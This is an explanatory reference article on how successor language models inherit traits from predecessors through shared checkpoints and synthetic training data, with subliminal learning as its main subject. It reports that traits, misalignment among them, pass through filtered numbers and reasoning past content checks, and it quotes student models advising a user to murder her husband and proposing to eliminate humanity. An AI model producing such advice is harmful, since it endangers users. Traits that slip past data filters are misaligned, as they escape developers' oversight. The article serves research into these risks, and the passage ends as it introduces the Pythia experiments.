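# Successor AI models that start from earlier checkpoints and train on their predecessors' output

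## How a new model version can inherit from an old one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make a new version, a developer can start from random weights or continue training from an older version's weights. Developers often continue from an older version because it is much cheaper. They also have older versions write some of the new version's training data. A new model may therefore resemble an old one because of its weights or its data, and when a developer uses both methods, it can be hard to tell which is responsible.

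The resemblance matters most for traits that nobody chose. A trait here is a behavioural tendency, such as a preference for some animal or a readiness to give harmful advice. If a developer overlooks a bad trait in one version, the next version might acquire it too.

### Training stages and checkpoints

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes this process. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes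 responses like the highly rated ones more likely.

Many developers now put another stage, midtraining, between pretraining and post-training. The word has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any intermediate phase of training on a mixture of general text and more specialized material, such as code and mathematics. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that developers also use midtraining to strengthen reasoning and the handling of long documents. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced.

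A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers save many checkpoints and can start training a new model from any of them, which engineers call a warm start. If the new training is also large-scale next-token prediction, it counts as continued pretraining. The earlier version is the predecessor. A successor is a later version that starts from the predecessor's weights or from the base model the predecessor was trained from.

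### Why developers reuse checkpoints, and what reuse costs

The main reasons to reuse an old model are to save money and time. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) argue that models go out of date within months, while few teams can afford to pretrain from scratch that often. Their group at NVIDIA took a model with 15 billion parameters (weights), already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained it on 300 billion more, under 4% of the original amount. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 48.9 to 55.7. Continuing with the original data mix raised the score to only 51.5, so more than half of the gain came from changes to the training recipe, chiefly a better choice of data.

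Compared with training from scratch, continued pretraining saves more compute with each new version. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Rate Path Switching Training Paradigm for Version Updates*, trained four successive versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with 10.5 billion tokens of new data for each update. Training from scratch repeats all the old data each time, so the four versions take 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 steps, or 100,000 in total. Continued pretraining takes 10,000 steps per version, or 40% of that total. Over ten versions, it would take about 18% as many steps as training from scratch.

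The reused models were worse, though, and they fell further behind with each update. On perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better, the second version trailed its from-scratch counterpart by 0.27, the third by 0.42 and the fourth by 0.51, on values of around 20. Wang and colleagues trace the gap to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A model turns out best when the learning rate falls to its minimum by the end of the run, but the resulting checkpoint is a poor starting point for the next run. They propose keeping one main run going at the maximum learning rate and branching off from it whenever a release is due, so that no release starts from the finished weights of another. This takes 58% as much compute as training from scratch and produces models of roughly the same quality.

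A second limit has to do with how much training the base model has already had. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran over 450 experiments in which they pretrained a small model on $D_1$ tokens and then trained it further on $D_2$ tokens, either on new material (code or mathematics) or after enlarging the model. One formula fitted the final error $L$ better than the alternatives they tried:

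$$L(D_1, D_2) = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1} + E$$

The other letters stand for positive constants. The amount of earlier training, $D_1$, appears in two places, with opposite effects. A larger $D_1$ lowers the first factor, since a better-trained base model begins the second stage with a lower error. But it also moves the exponent of $D_2$ towards zero, so each further token brings a smaller improvement. Liew and Kato doubled a 0.5-billion-parameter model in size and continued training it. At first it outperformed a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but with enough tokens the from-scratch model overtook it.

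These were small models, with no base model above 1 billion parameters. The formula also predicts that lightly trained base models will eventually overtake heavily trained ones, but Liew and Kato's results were too noisy to confirm this. Still, the heavily trained case is the relevant one in industry. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production systems use hundreds to thousands of training tokens per parameter, while the most efficient use of training compute is roughly 20. Developers accept the extra training because it gives them a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that very long pretraining can also make models of several sizes and architectures adapt worse to fine-tuning. Together these findings suggest that a developer can build several versions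 on one base model, but that at some point a fresh pretraining run becomes the better choice.

### Three kinds of successor

Successors differ in which weights they start from, and so in how much of the predecessor they contain before their own training begins.

| Kind of successor | Starting weights | New training | Do the starting weights include the predecessor's post-training? |
|---|---|---|---|
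| Same-base | The predecessor's base model, unchanged | Post-training | No |
| Extended-base | The predecessor's base model | Continued pretraining, then post-training | No |
| Finished-model | The predecessor's post-trained weights | Usually more post-training | Yes |

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI released five major updates to the version in ChatGPT, each with new post-training. OpenAI generally describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. That would make the updates same-base successors, but OpenAI does not say that the base model stayed the same through all five.

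Version numbers are a poor guide to what kind of inheritance took place. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the claim in its title without attributing it to OpenAI. If the claim is right, GPT-5.5 did not inherit its weights from GPT-5.4 despite the small change in number, while the apparently larger step to GPT-5 did not involve a full retraining. A whole-number step can also focus on post-training. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) associates the scaling-up of pretraining with Grok 3 and then turns to reinforcement learning, so a reader can't tell whether Grok 4 has a new base model.

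People sometimes use "new base model" or "new foundation model" for an old pretraining checkpoint that a developer has put through a new midtraining stage with more recent data. Such a model is an extended-base successor, and most of the computation used to train it may have been done years earlier. The phrase "new base model" therefore doesn't establish that a model was trained from scratch.

### How a predecessor's output enters training

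Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. The model that writes it is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. When a new version trains on its predecessor's output, the predecessor is the teacher.

The most familiar kind of synthetic data consists of answers to prompts, often with the reasoning behind them. For example, the ideal responses OpenAI uses for fine-tuning are "written by humans or existing models". Training a student model to imitate a teacher model is called distillation. In hard-label distillation, the student trains only on the text the teacher produced. In soft-label distillation, it also trains on the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token, which provides far more information per word.

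A predecessor's text can also enter much earlier, during pretraining or midtraining. For example, a developer may train on web pages that a model has paraphrased, or on questions and answers it has made from a textbook chapter. *OctoThinker* (2025) lists using large-scale synthetic data as one purpose of midtraining. Such text shapes the base model, so it can affect every version the developer later builds on that base.

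A predecessor can also shape its successor less obviously, through scores and preference labels. In reinforcement learning, it can rate the successor's responses or pick the better of two responses to make preference data. A model in this role is also called a teacher. If the successor wrote the responses itself, it trains on none of the teacher's text, but the teacher's scores and choices still determine which of the successor's habits grow stronger.

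### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gave a name to the possibility that a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait. In the paper's best-known example, the researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and then have it generate sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that departs from a strict numerical format, so no owl appears in the data. They train one student on these numbers and a control student on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction, then ask both about their favourite animal. If the first student names owls more often, the preference must have been transmitted through some statistical pattern in the numbers. The paper links the effect to shared initialization and supports the link with a theorem about a single small training step. Shared initialization strictly means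 that teacher and student begin fine-tuning from identical weights, but the term can also be used more loosely to mean only that their weights descend from a common checkpoint. Drift is the change in weights between that checkpoint and the point where the student begins to train on the teacher's data.

### Three routes of inheritance

A trait can pass from predecessor to successor through the weights, through visible content in the data, or through hidden patterns in the data.

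A successor can inherit traits through its starting weights without training on synthetic data. A finished-model successor starts with everything its predecessor learned in post-training, wanted or not, and keeps whatever its new training does not change. Same-base and extended-base successors share with the predecessor what the base model learned in pretraining. Their starting weights predate the predecessor's post-training, so they cannot inherit traits that first arose there through the weights.

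Data ordinarily shapes a model through visible content: a trait appears in the text, and the student imitates it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward signal for that personality gave higher scores to responses that mentioned such creatures. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the model's own responses, including those that mentioned goblins, went back into fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many such mentions.

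A trait shared by two model generations can come from applying the same training recipe twice. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. If The Next Web is right about GPT-5.5's base model, the habit cannot have come from GPT-5.4's weights. The goblins in the fine-tuning data are an obvious candidate, but GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward signal may have recreated the habit independently.

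Once OpenAI knew what to look for, it could remove the reward signal and filter out training data with creature words. Hidden patterns can't be filtered this way. In the owl example, the trait is carried by the choice of numbers, so a filter that searches for owls, or for anything a reader would connect with owls, finds nothing to remove. Subliminal learning could pass traits between model generations through such patterns, and its link to shared initialization makes successors the natural place to look for it. A same-base successor has the same base model as the predecessor whose answers it trains on, while an extended-base successor has drifted away from that base by the time it trains on the answers. For a finished-model successor, hidden transmission matters mainly when the developer has trained a trait out of the weights and risks putting it back by training on the predecessor's text.

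A real successor also differs from the student in the owl experiment because it trains on data from many sources, not only its predecessor's output, and much of its other training may counteract the trait. The question is whether hidden patterns carry traits from one real model generation to the next under those conditions.

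## What identical starting weights guarantee, and what further training changes

The main theoretical reason to expect hidden transmission between model generations is a theorem by Cloud and colleagues about one small training step from identical starting weights. A successor takes many steps and often goes through other training before it trains on its predecessor's text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A short calculation shows how much of the guarantee still holds.

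### One small step from identical weights

A teacher network starts with weights $\theta_0$ and trains for one step of gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces a loss, or measure of error. The loss might be the network's error in predicting the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". A student network also starts with weights $\theta_0$ and trains for one small step to match the teacher's outputs on any inputs, such as requests for numbers. Cloud and colleagues prove that the student cannot move away from the teacher, and one of them explains in a discussion of the paper that "away" means toward a higher value of the loss that the teacher trained on. The student therefore predicts the owl sentence at least as well as before, although it never trained on that sentence.

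A linear approximation is enough to see why. Let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + D$, and collect the network's outputs on all the training inputs in one vector $f(\theta)$. Let $J$ be the derivative of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$, a matrix whose entries give the change in each output per unit change in each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the original network's by $JD$. The student minimizes half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, so one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its weights by

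$$s = \eta\, J^\top\big(f(\theta_0 + D) - f(\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta\, J^\top J D.$$

The inner product of this step with $D$ is positive if the student moves the teacher's way:

$$s \cdot D = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, |JD|^2 \ge 0.$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, and $D$ was a step that lowered the teacher's loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too unless $JD$ is zero. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that a small enough step with a positive inner product also brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. Language models train on probabilities rather than squared errors. For that case, Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, derives the same expression with one extra matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, and this matrix cannot make the inner product negative.

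The proof works because $J$ appears twice, once to turn the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, and again when the student's training turns that change in outputs back into a change in weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this symmetry matters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The paper used a small network with ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits, which also shifted its extra outputs because all outputs share the same hidden layer. The student trained only on random noise, learning to match the teacher's extra outputs. It then classified 75.16% of real digits correctly if it had the teacher's starting weights, but 9.52%, about what guessing would give, if it had different ones.

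The guarantee is weak, though. A commenter on the paper objected that the theorem allows the student to move at right angles to the teacher's displacement, and so to learn nothing of the trait. One author agreed that the theorem was fairly limited and said they would not have predicted the paper's results from it, but added that it rules out half of the conceivable outcomes and that this result is not obvious. They had asked two language models, o3 and Opus 4, whether a student that learns to match its teacher on some inputs could end up further from it on others. Both answered yes, which is wrong under the theorem's conditions.

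Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, show what happens when $JD$ carries little of the trait. They mainly study quantum models, but they also trained ordinary networks on both digits and pictures of clothing. They retrained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student from the same clean checkpoint to copy only the teacher's digit outputs. In convolutional networks, the confusion left almost no trace in the digit outputs, and the students did not pick it up. In a narrow fully connected network, about 11% of the relevant displacement was visible in those outputs, and students made the swap at 41% of the teacher's rate, with a wide margin of error. Identical starting weights were therefore not enough to guarantee transfer. They are not strictly necessary either, since Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*,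 found some transfer between small language models with different initial weights.

### A student that has already drifted

The extension to successors that follows is this reference's own calculation, not a published result. Suppose that the student's drift is $d$ and that $J$ has not changed. The student's outputs have already shifted by $Jd$, so training has to close a gap of $J(D-d)$:

$$s = \eta\, J^\top J (D - d), \qquad s \cdot D = \eta\,\big(|JD|^2 - (JD)\cdot(Jd)\big).$$

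The second term can be larger than the first, in which case the student moves away from the trait.

Consider a network with two weights, one output and $J = [1,\ 0.5]$. The teacher acquired its trait by raising the first weight by one, so $D = (1, 0)$. The student's other training has raised the second weight by three, so $d = (0, 3)$. The teacher's output is 1 above the original network's, and the student's is 1.5 above. To match the teacher, the student has to lower its output by 0.5. Gradient descent does this by lowering both weights, including the one that carries the trait. Per unit of learning rate, the step is $(-0.5,\ -0.25)$, and its inner product with $D$ is $-0.5$.

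The student still moves closer to the teacher overall, because its step has a positive inner product of 0.25 with $D - d$, the direction from student to teacher. But it gets closer mostly by undoing the drift, and in this example it loses some of the trait as a result.

A control student starts from the same drifted weights but has the original network as its teacher. It has to lower its output by 1.5, so the inner product of its step with $D$ is $-1.5$. The student of the trait teacher ends up one unit further along $D$ than the control. This gap is the same for any drift, because subtracting the control's step removes $d$ and leaves $\eta J^\top J D$, whose inner product with $D$ is again $\eta|JD|^2$.

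| Drift before the data | Movement along $D$, student of the trait teacher | Movement along $D$, control student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| $(0, 3)$ | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| $(0, -3)$ | +2.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

A before-and-after comparison would be misleading in both drifted cases. With a drift of $(0, 3)$, the teacher's data would appear to have weakened the trait. With the opposite drift, the trait would appear to have caused a movement of 2.5, although 1.5 of that would have happened anyway.

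The same problem arises without drift if the teacher has learned more than one thing. A real predecessor differs from its base model by all of its post-training. If $P$ is everything in that post-training except the trait, the step becomes $\eta J^\top J(P + D - d)$, and $P$ can push the student either way along $D$. To cancel $P$, the control teacher needs the same post-training without the trait. Tang and colleagues come close to this in some experiments, where they fine-tune one copy of a model on synthetic documents about a favourite animal and a placebo copy on documents that mention no animals. They then subtract the results of the placebo's student from those of the other copy's student.

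In the simplest experiments, the control student differs little from the original model. Li and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a hidden preference for cats and trained a student on numbers it generated. The student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a control student and 3.1% for the original model. A successor may have a large drift and a small effect, and it has no control to separate the two. To make one, a developer would have to build a second predecessor without the trait and train a second successor on its output. A change in a trait from one release to the next is therefore poor evidence for or against hidden transmission.

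### When the derivative itself changes

Long further training also changes how the network's outputs respond to its weights. Let $K$ be the derivative at the drifted student's weights, while $J$ still describes the common checkpoint from which the teacher came. Compared with the control, the trait now contributes

$$\eta\,(KD)\cdot(JD).$$

Here $JD$ is the shift in outputs when the common checkpoint moves by $D$, and $KD$ is the shift the same move would cause in the drifted student's outputs. If the two shifts agree, their product is positive and the teacher's text pushes the student towards the trait. If they are unrelated, the product is close to zero, and if they are opposed, it is negative. In the two-weight example, a change from $J = [1,\ 0.5]$ to $K = [-0.2,\ 0.5]$ would change the trait's contribution from $+1$ to $-0.2$.

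Networks that start from different random weights are an extreme case. In Madl's digit experiments, the corresponding overlap between such networks was zero or negative in every direction tested, and the students classified digits no better than chance. A continued base model should fall somewhere between this case and the theorem's, but the algebra doesn't determine where. Also, $D$ produced the trait at the common checkpoint, and moving a much-changed network in the same direction might produce something else.

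Transmission depends on the drift between student and teacher. Changes shared by both do not weaken it. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights of two small chat models and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Animal preferences then transferred 1.9 times as strongly as before in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. So if a developer extends an old base model and then trains both a teacher and a new release from the extended version, the drift between them starts again from zero, however far both are from the original checkpoint.

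### Applying this to the three kinds of successor

A successor trained from the same base model comes closest to meeting the theorem's conditions. If its post-training starts with the predecessor's answers, $d = 0$ and $J$ is unchanged. Other fine-tuning beforehand adds some drift, though probably much less than another round of pretraining would. Even with no drift, the guarantee applies to the predecessor's displacement as a whole. For a single trait within it, only the difference from a control is certain to be positive or zero.

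By the time an extended-base successor trains on its predecessor's answers, both $d$ and the change from $J$ to $K$ may be large, and the calculation no longer determines even the direction of the effect. If a developer instead mixes the predecessor's text into the continued pretraining from the first step, the student starts training on that text at the common checkpoint, before any drift. The theorem's conditions on the weights then hold at the start, but the other data in the mix also changes the weights, and a great deal of training follows.

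A successor that starts from the finished predecessor already has the trait. Its drift from the base model initially equals the predecessor's entire displacement, so their outputs match and training on the predecessor's text does not move the successor's weights on average. If later training removes a fraction $a$ of the trait and changes nothing else, then $d = (1-a)D$ and the inner product is $a\,\eta\,|JD|^2$. Training on the text can therefore restore only what was removed, and its effect is stronger the more the developer removed. The text can also preserve a trait by replacing data that would have weakened it. Training a control student on text from a teacher without the trait would move its weights away from the trait, which is why the difference between the two students is still $\eta|JD|^2$.

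### What a single step leaves out

Real training takes many thousands of steps, and each one starts from weights that the previous step changed. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed an MNIST student throughout training, over 100 runs. The student's steps pointed towards better digit recognition 78% of the time, but only slightly. The average cosine between a step and the direction that improves digit recognition was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These small alignments added up to an average accuracy of 55%. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

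Li and colleagues' explanation is that a positive component persists at every step, while the disturbances from changing derivatives and unrelated examples average out to zero. That may be reasonable for a student that starts close to its teacher. But an extended-base successor has already drifted by the first step, and that drift would disturb every later step in a similar way, so there is less reason to expect its effect to average out. Zhang and Chen found that transmission has limits even when the student has not drifted. As they moved the teacher further from the shared starting weights, transmission rose at first and then declined, which they attribute to the linear approximation failing.

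An optimizer that rescales updates can break the guarantee even when the starting weights are identical. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) lists weight decay and the rescaling in AdamW, a widely used optimizer, among the things a first-order account leaves out. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and its first step moves almost every weight by the same amount. With $J = [1,\ -0.1]$ and $D = (1, 2)$, plain gradient descent gives a positive inner product of 0.64, but equal-sized movements in the same directions give $-1$. However, Kitkana and Arora used Adam, which rescales in the same way, and transmission still occurred.

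The theorem also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's full, unaltered outputs. A developer usually has sampled text, which adds noise, and keeps only some of it, such as the correct answers. A member of Cloud's team confirms in the same discussion that the theorem does not cover filtered responses. It also does not cover the rest of a successor's training data.

Reinforcement learning fits the proof less well, because the successor trains on its own responses and doesn't learn to match its predecessor's outputs. The closest evidence comes from a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supervises the student on it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that teachers with harmful tendencies from fine-tuning passed some misalignment to initially aligned students this way. A predecessor that only picks the better of two responses provides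 much less information, and the linear argument gives no prediction for that case.

Finally, $|JD|^2$ does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire. Madl compared 54 kinds of random input in the digit experiment and found that $|JD|^2$, adjusted for the length of $D$, had almost no relation to the students' accuracy (a rank correlation of $-0.10$), while the cosine between the student's first step and $D$ had a correlation of 0.95. The choice of prompts also made a large difference in Li and colleagues' Qwen experiment. Students chose the cat in 90.8% of answers after training on the teacher's random numbers, but in only 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions, which is still over ten times the 3.2% baseline. Most of the text a predecessor writes for its successor probably resembles the medical answers more than the numbers.

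## GPT-4o and GPT-4.1: transfer measured between two released models

The theory leaves open whether a predecessor's text would strengthen or weaken a trait in an extended-base successor. Only an experiment can settle that, and Cloud and colleagues ran one in the study that introduced subliminal learning, published in July 2025 and extended in *Nature* in April 2026. In most of the study's experiments, the teacher and student come from the same model, but one test pairs two released models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI probably built on the same pretrained model.

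### How the experiments worked

In the main preference experiments, including the owl example, the teacher got its trait from a system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before every request. The format filter removed between 23% and 38% of the teacher's number sequences, and the researchers randomly selected 10,000 of the rest so that every student had the same amount of data. The control student trained on an equally large dataset that the same model wrote without the system prompt.

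A system prompt changes what a model writes but not its weights, whereas the teacher in the theorem gets its trait from a training step, as a real predecessor would. When a reader asked about this difference, Cloud and colleagues replied that they had also fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and that this worked too.

The researchers repeated the experiment with computer code and with chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out, in this case while solving math problems. They also used a misaligned teacher, a model that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from this teacher's number sequences. They kept its reasoning only when the solution was correct and showed no sign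 of misalignment. Of all the datasets in the study, this filtered reasoning looks most like what a developer would use, because correct worked solutions from an existing model are ordinary post-training material.

### What the students picked up

Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The model is given as GPT-4.1 in the press release, but as GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the family, in the paper's description of the method. OpenAI pretrained nano separately from the standard GPT-4.1, so the 60% figure does not estimate transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

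The effect also appeared with code and with reasoning, but not for every combination of trait and data. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a later post, reports that GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code. The post calls such experiments very fragile because the traits that transfer depend on the model, the kind of data and the training settings.

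Misalignment also transferred. Students trained on the misaligned teacher's numbers or reasoning gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while the control students did not. One student advised a user who had had enough of her husband to kill him, and Live Science took the title of its article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, from that answer. Another student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity.

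Cloud and colleagues tried and failed to transfer other traits, such as wealth-seeking behaviour, and they describe favourite animals and trees as simplistic traits that may not represent more complex ones. A reader who reproduced the owl result with GPT-4.1 nano found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal 1.05% of the time, compared with less than 0.0005% for the original model. The student also said "owl" more often when asked for any three-letter word. Part of the measured preference may therefore be a general tendency to produce the word "owl". That can't be the whole explanation for transfer, because harmful advice doesn't depend on any one word.

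### Could the data contain readable clues?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested to Scientific American that Cloud and colleagues may not have removed every meaningful reference to the trait. They had looked for such references by prompting language models to classify the data, putting examples into a model's context to see whether it could pick up the trait by reading them, and inspecting many examples by hand. None of these methods reliably detected the trait.

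These checks can't rule out a clue that nobody thought to look for. A stronger test is to train a different model on the same data. If the numbers contained clues with a general meaning, other capable models should be able to learn from them too.

### Training one model on another model's numbers

Cloud and colleagues made teachers from several models and trained students made from other models on numbers the teachers generated. The results for animal preferences were as follows.

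| Teacher and student | Same pretrained model underneath? | Did preferences transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano and itself | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 | No | No |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, to one another | No | Not reliably |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in both directions | Probably | Yes |

The failure with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, is the less informative of the two. *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) points out that Qwen showed much weaker subliminal learning than the GPT models in the original study, so a Qwen student might have learned little from any teacher. GPT-4.1 nano does learn from its own numbers, so its failure to learn from the standard GPT-4.1 is more informative. A difference in how the models split numbers into tokens can't explain that failure, because all three GPT-4.1 models use the same tokenizer.

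The researchers ran each combination at least five times, with a different animal each time, and tested whether the average increase differed from zero at roughly the 95% level. With so few animals, this test can miss a real effect. If a student gained 50 percentage points for one animal and nothing for four others, the average gain would be 10 points with a standard error of 10, which is far from significant. The choice of animals also affects the size of the result. GPT-4.1 nano's transfer to itself differed between two parts of the experiment that used different sets of animals.

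The transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, if it was significant in both directions. The four GPT models form six pairs. If no transfer occurred between any of them, and each direction had an independent 2.5% chance of a false positive, the probability that at least one pair would show false positives in both directions would be about 0.4%. This figure is rough because the runs are not fully independent.

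Size is harder to rule out as an explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini and nano are smaller than the standard GPT-4.1 and also differ from it in pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may have the same architecture. A cleaner comparison would include a third model with that architecture but a separate pretraining run, which Cloud and colleagues did not have. Their theorem and digit experiments favour the common checkpoint as the explanation, but a shared architecture could also explain the GPT results on their own.

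Other researchers besides Tang and colleagues have found hidden transfer between models with no common checkpoint. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can pass on positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another. Ordinary prose has many more ways than a list of numbers to carry an association that any model could learn. The *Nature* version of Cloud and colleagues' study adds a finding of some transfer between digit classifiers with different initializations.

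### Where GPT-4.1 came from

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and the three GPT-4.1 models in April 2025. The best evidence of a common origin comes from Latent Space's *GPT 4.1* (2025), a podcast episode published the day after the GPT-4.1 launch. Michelle Pokrass, who led a post-training team at OpenAI, said that nano and mini each had a new pretraining run, while the largest model was "a new mid train". She credited new post-training techniques with a significant part of the improvement.

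Since midtraining follows pretraining, the remark implies that the standard GPT-4.1 reuses an older model, which Pokrass did not name. Cloud and colleagues cite her interview for the claim that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same initialization, which is more than she said. In their blog post, they write more cautiously that the two models transfer to each other "likely because they were both trained from the same checkpoint".

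Pokrass seems to say the same in a second interview, on Redpoint's podcast. According to an automated summary on TubeGraph, the standard GPT-4.1 received a "mid-train", or freshness update, and the two smaller models were new pretraining runs. The summary also describes about three months of work on GPT-4o's weaknesses before the training experiments began.

Microsoft's *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry and GitHub developers* (2025) calls GPT-4.1 "the latest iteration of the GPT-4o model". Its summary also places GPT-4.1 mini and nano in the GPT-4o series, although OpenAI pretrained both from scratch. Microsoft is probably describing a product line, so its wording adds little evidence about whether GPT-4.1 started from GPT-4o's weights.

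GPT-4o is still the most plausible starting point. The other obvious candidate, GPT-4.5, is much larger than GPT-4.1 by Pokrass's account, and developers do not normally make a much smaller model by continuing to train a large one. The starting point could also be an unreleased model. The transfer result is consistent with a common checkpoint too, and one reader of the study proposed using such tests to detect a model's ancestry. But it would be circular to infer the common checkpoint from the transfer and then cite this pair as evidence that common checkpoints allow transfer. The interview does not depend on the transfer result, because it came out three months before the study.

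### How much training separates the two models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists June 2024 as GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. That is a month after GPT-4o launched, so GPT-4.1 must have trained on text that the original GPT-4o was not trained on. GPT-4.1 can process 1 million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for earlier GPT-4o models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, it completed 54.6% of tasks, while the November 2024 version of GPT-4o completed 33.2%. According to the summary of the Redpoint interview, the team gave more weight to coding data and less to chat data.

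All this suggests substantial further training, but OpenAI has not published the number of tokens, and a benchmark gain doesn't measure how far the weights moved. OpenAI also says that it gradually incorporated many of GPT-4.1's improvements into ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, but doesn't explain how. If the GPT-4o version in the experiment had already been through some of the same training as GPT-4.1, the drift between them would be smaller than the release dates suggest.

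### From the experiment to a real successor

If GPT-4.1 did start from GPT-4o's base model, it is an extended-base successor, and the experiment shows that midtraining and a new round of post-training neither stopped a preference from passing from predecessor to successor nor reversed its direction. The algebra could not settle this. The test was harder than real development in one respect, because the student was the finished GPT-4.1, with all of its drift. A developer would normally use the predecessor's text at an earlier stage, when the student has drifted less.

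In other respects the test was much easier. The researchers chose the trait, implanted it in the teacher and then fine-tuned the student only on that teacher's numbers. A real predecessor's unintended traits may be weaker than one produced by an explicit instruction to love owls. The test between different models covered only animal preferences. Cloud and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass between copies of the same model, but whether it would pass from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 is unknown.

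There is also no public evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 on text written by GPT-4o. When a host on Latent Space asked whether GPT-4.1 was a distillation of GPT-4.5, Pokrass replied that distillation was especially useful for small models and that her team had carried some of GPT-4.5's strengths over to GPT-4.1. She did not confirm that GPT-4.5 had written any of the training data, and she did not mention GPT-4o as a teacher. She said the team used OpenAI's models to sort anonymized prompts from developers and find kinds of instruction that its models handled badly. Using an older model this way influences what the team evaluates and tries to improve, without the new model having to train on any of the older model's text.

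The transfer from GPT-4.1 back to GPT-4o could also matter in practice. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT after it began work on GPT-4.1. If it trained GPT-4o on GPT-4.1's answers to bring over the improvements, the older model was the student of the newer one.

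## Pythia and OLMo: transfer between earlier and later checkpoints

The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiment does not show how far apart the two models' weights are, or whether transfer depended on a common checkpoint or only on a common architecture. Researchers can study both questions directly in open models that have checkpoints from throughout pretraining and related models that differ from them in one known respect. Tang and colleagues did so in October 2026, in the closest controlled test so far of a predecessor teaching a successor that has had more training.

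Most of the experiments use Pythia, a family of base models that the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public text collection. The most-used version has 160 million parameters and trained for 143,000 steps. Many of the tests were repeated on OLMo models with 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a project that pretrained the same architecture on several different web corpora.

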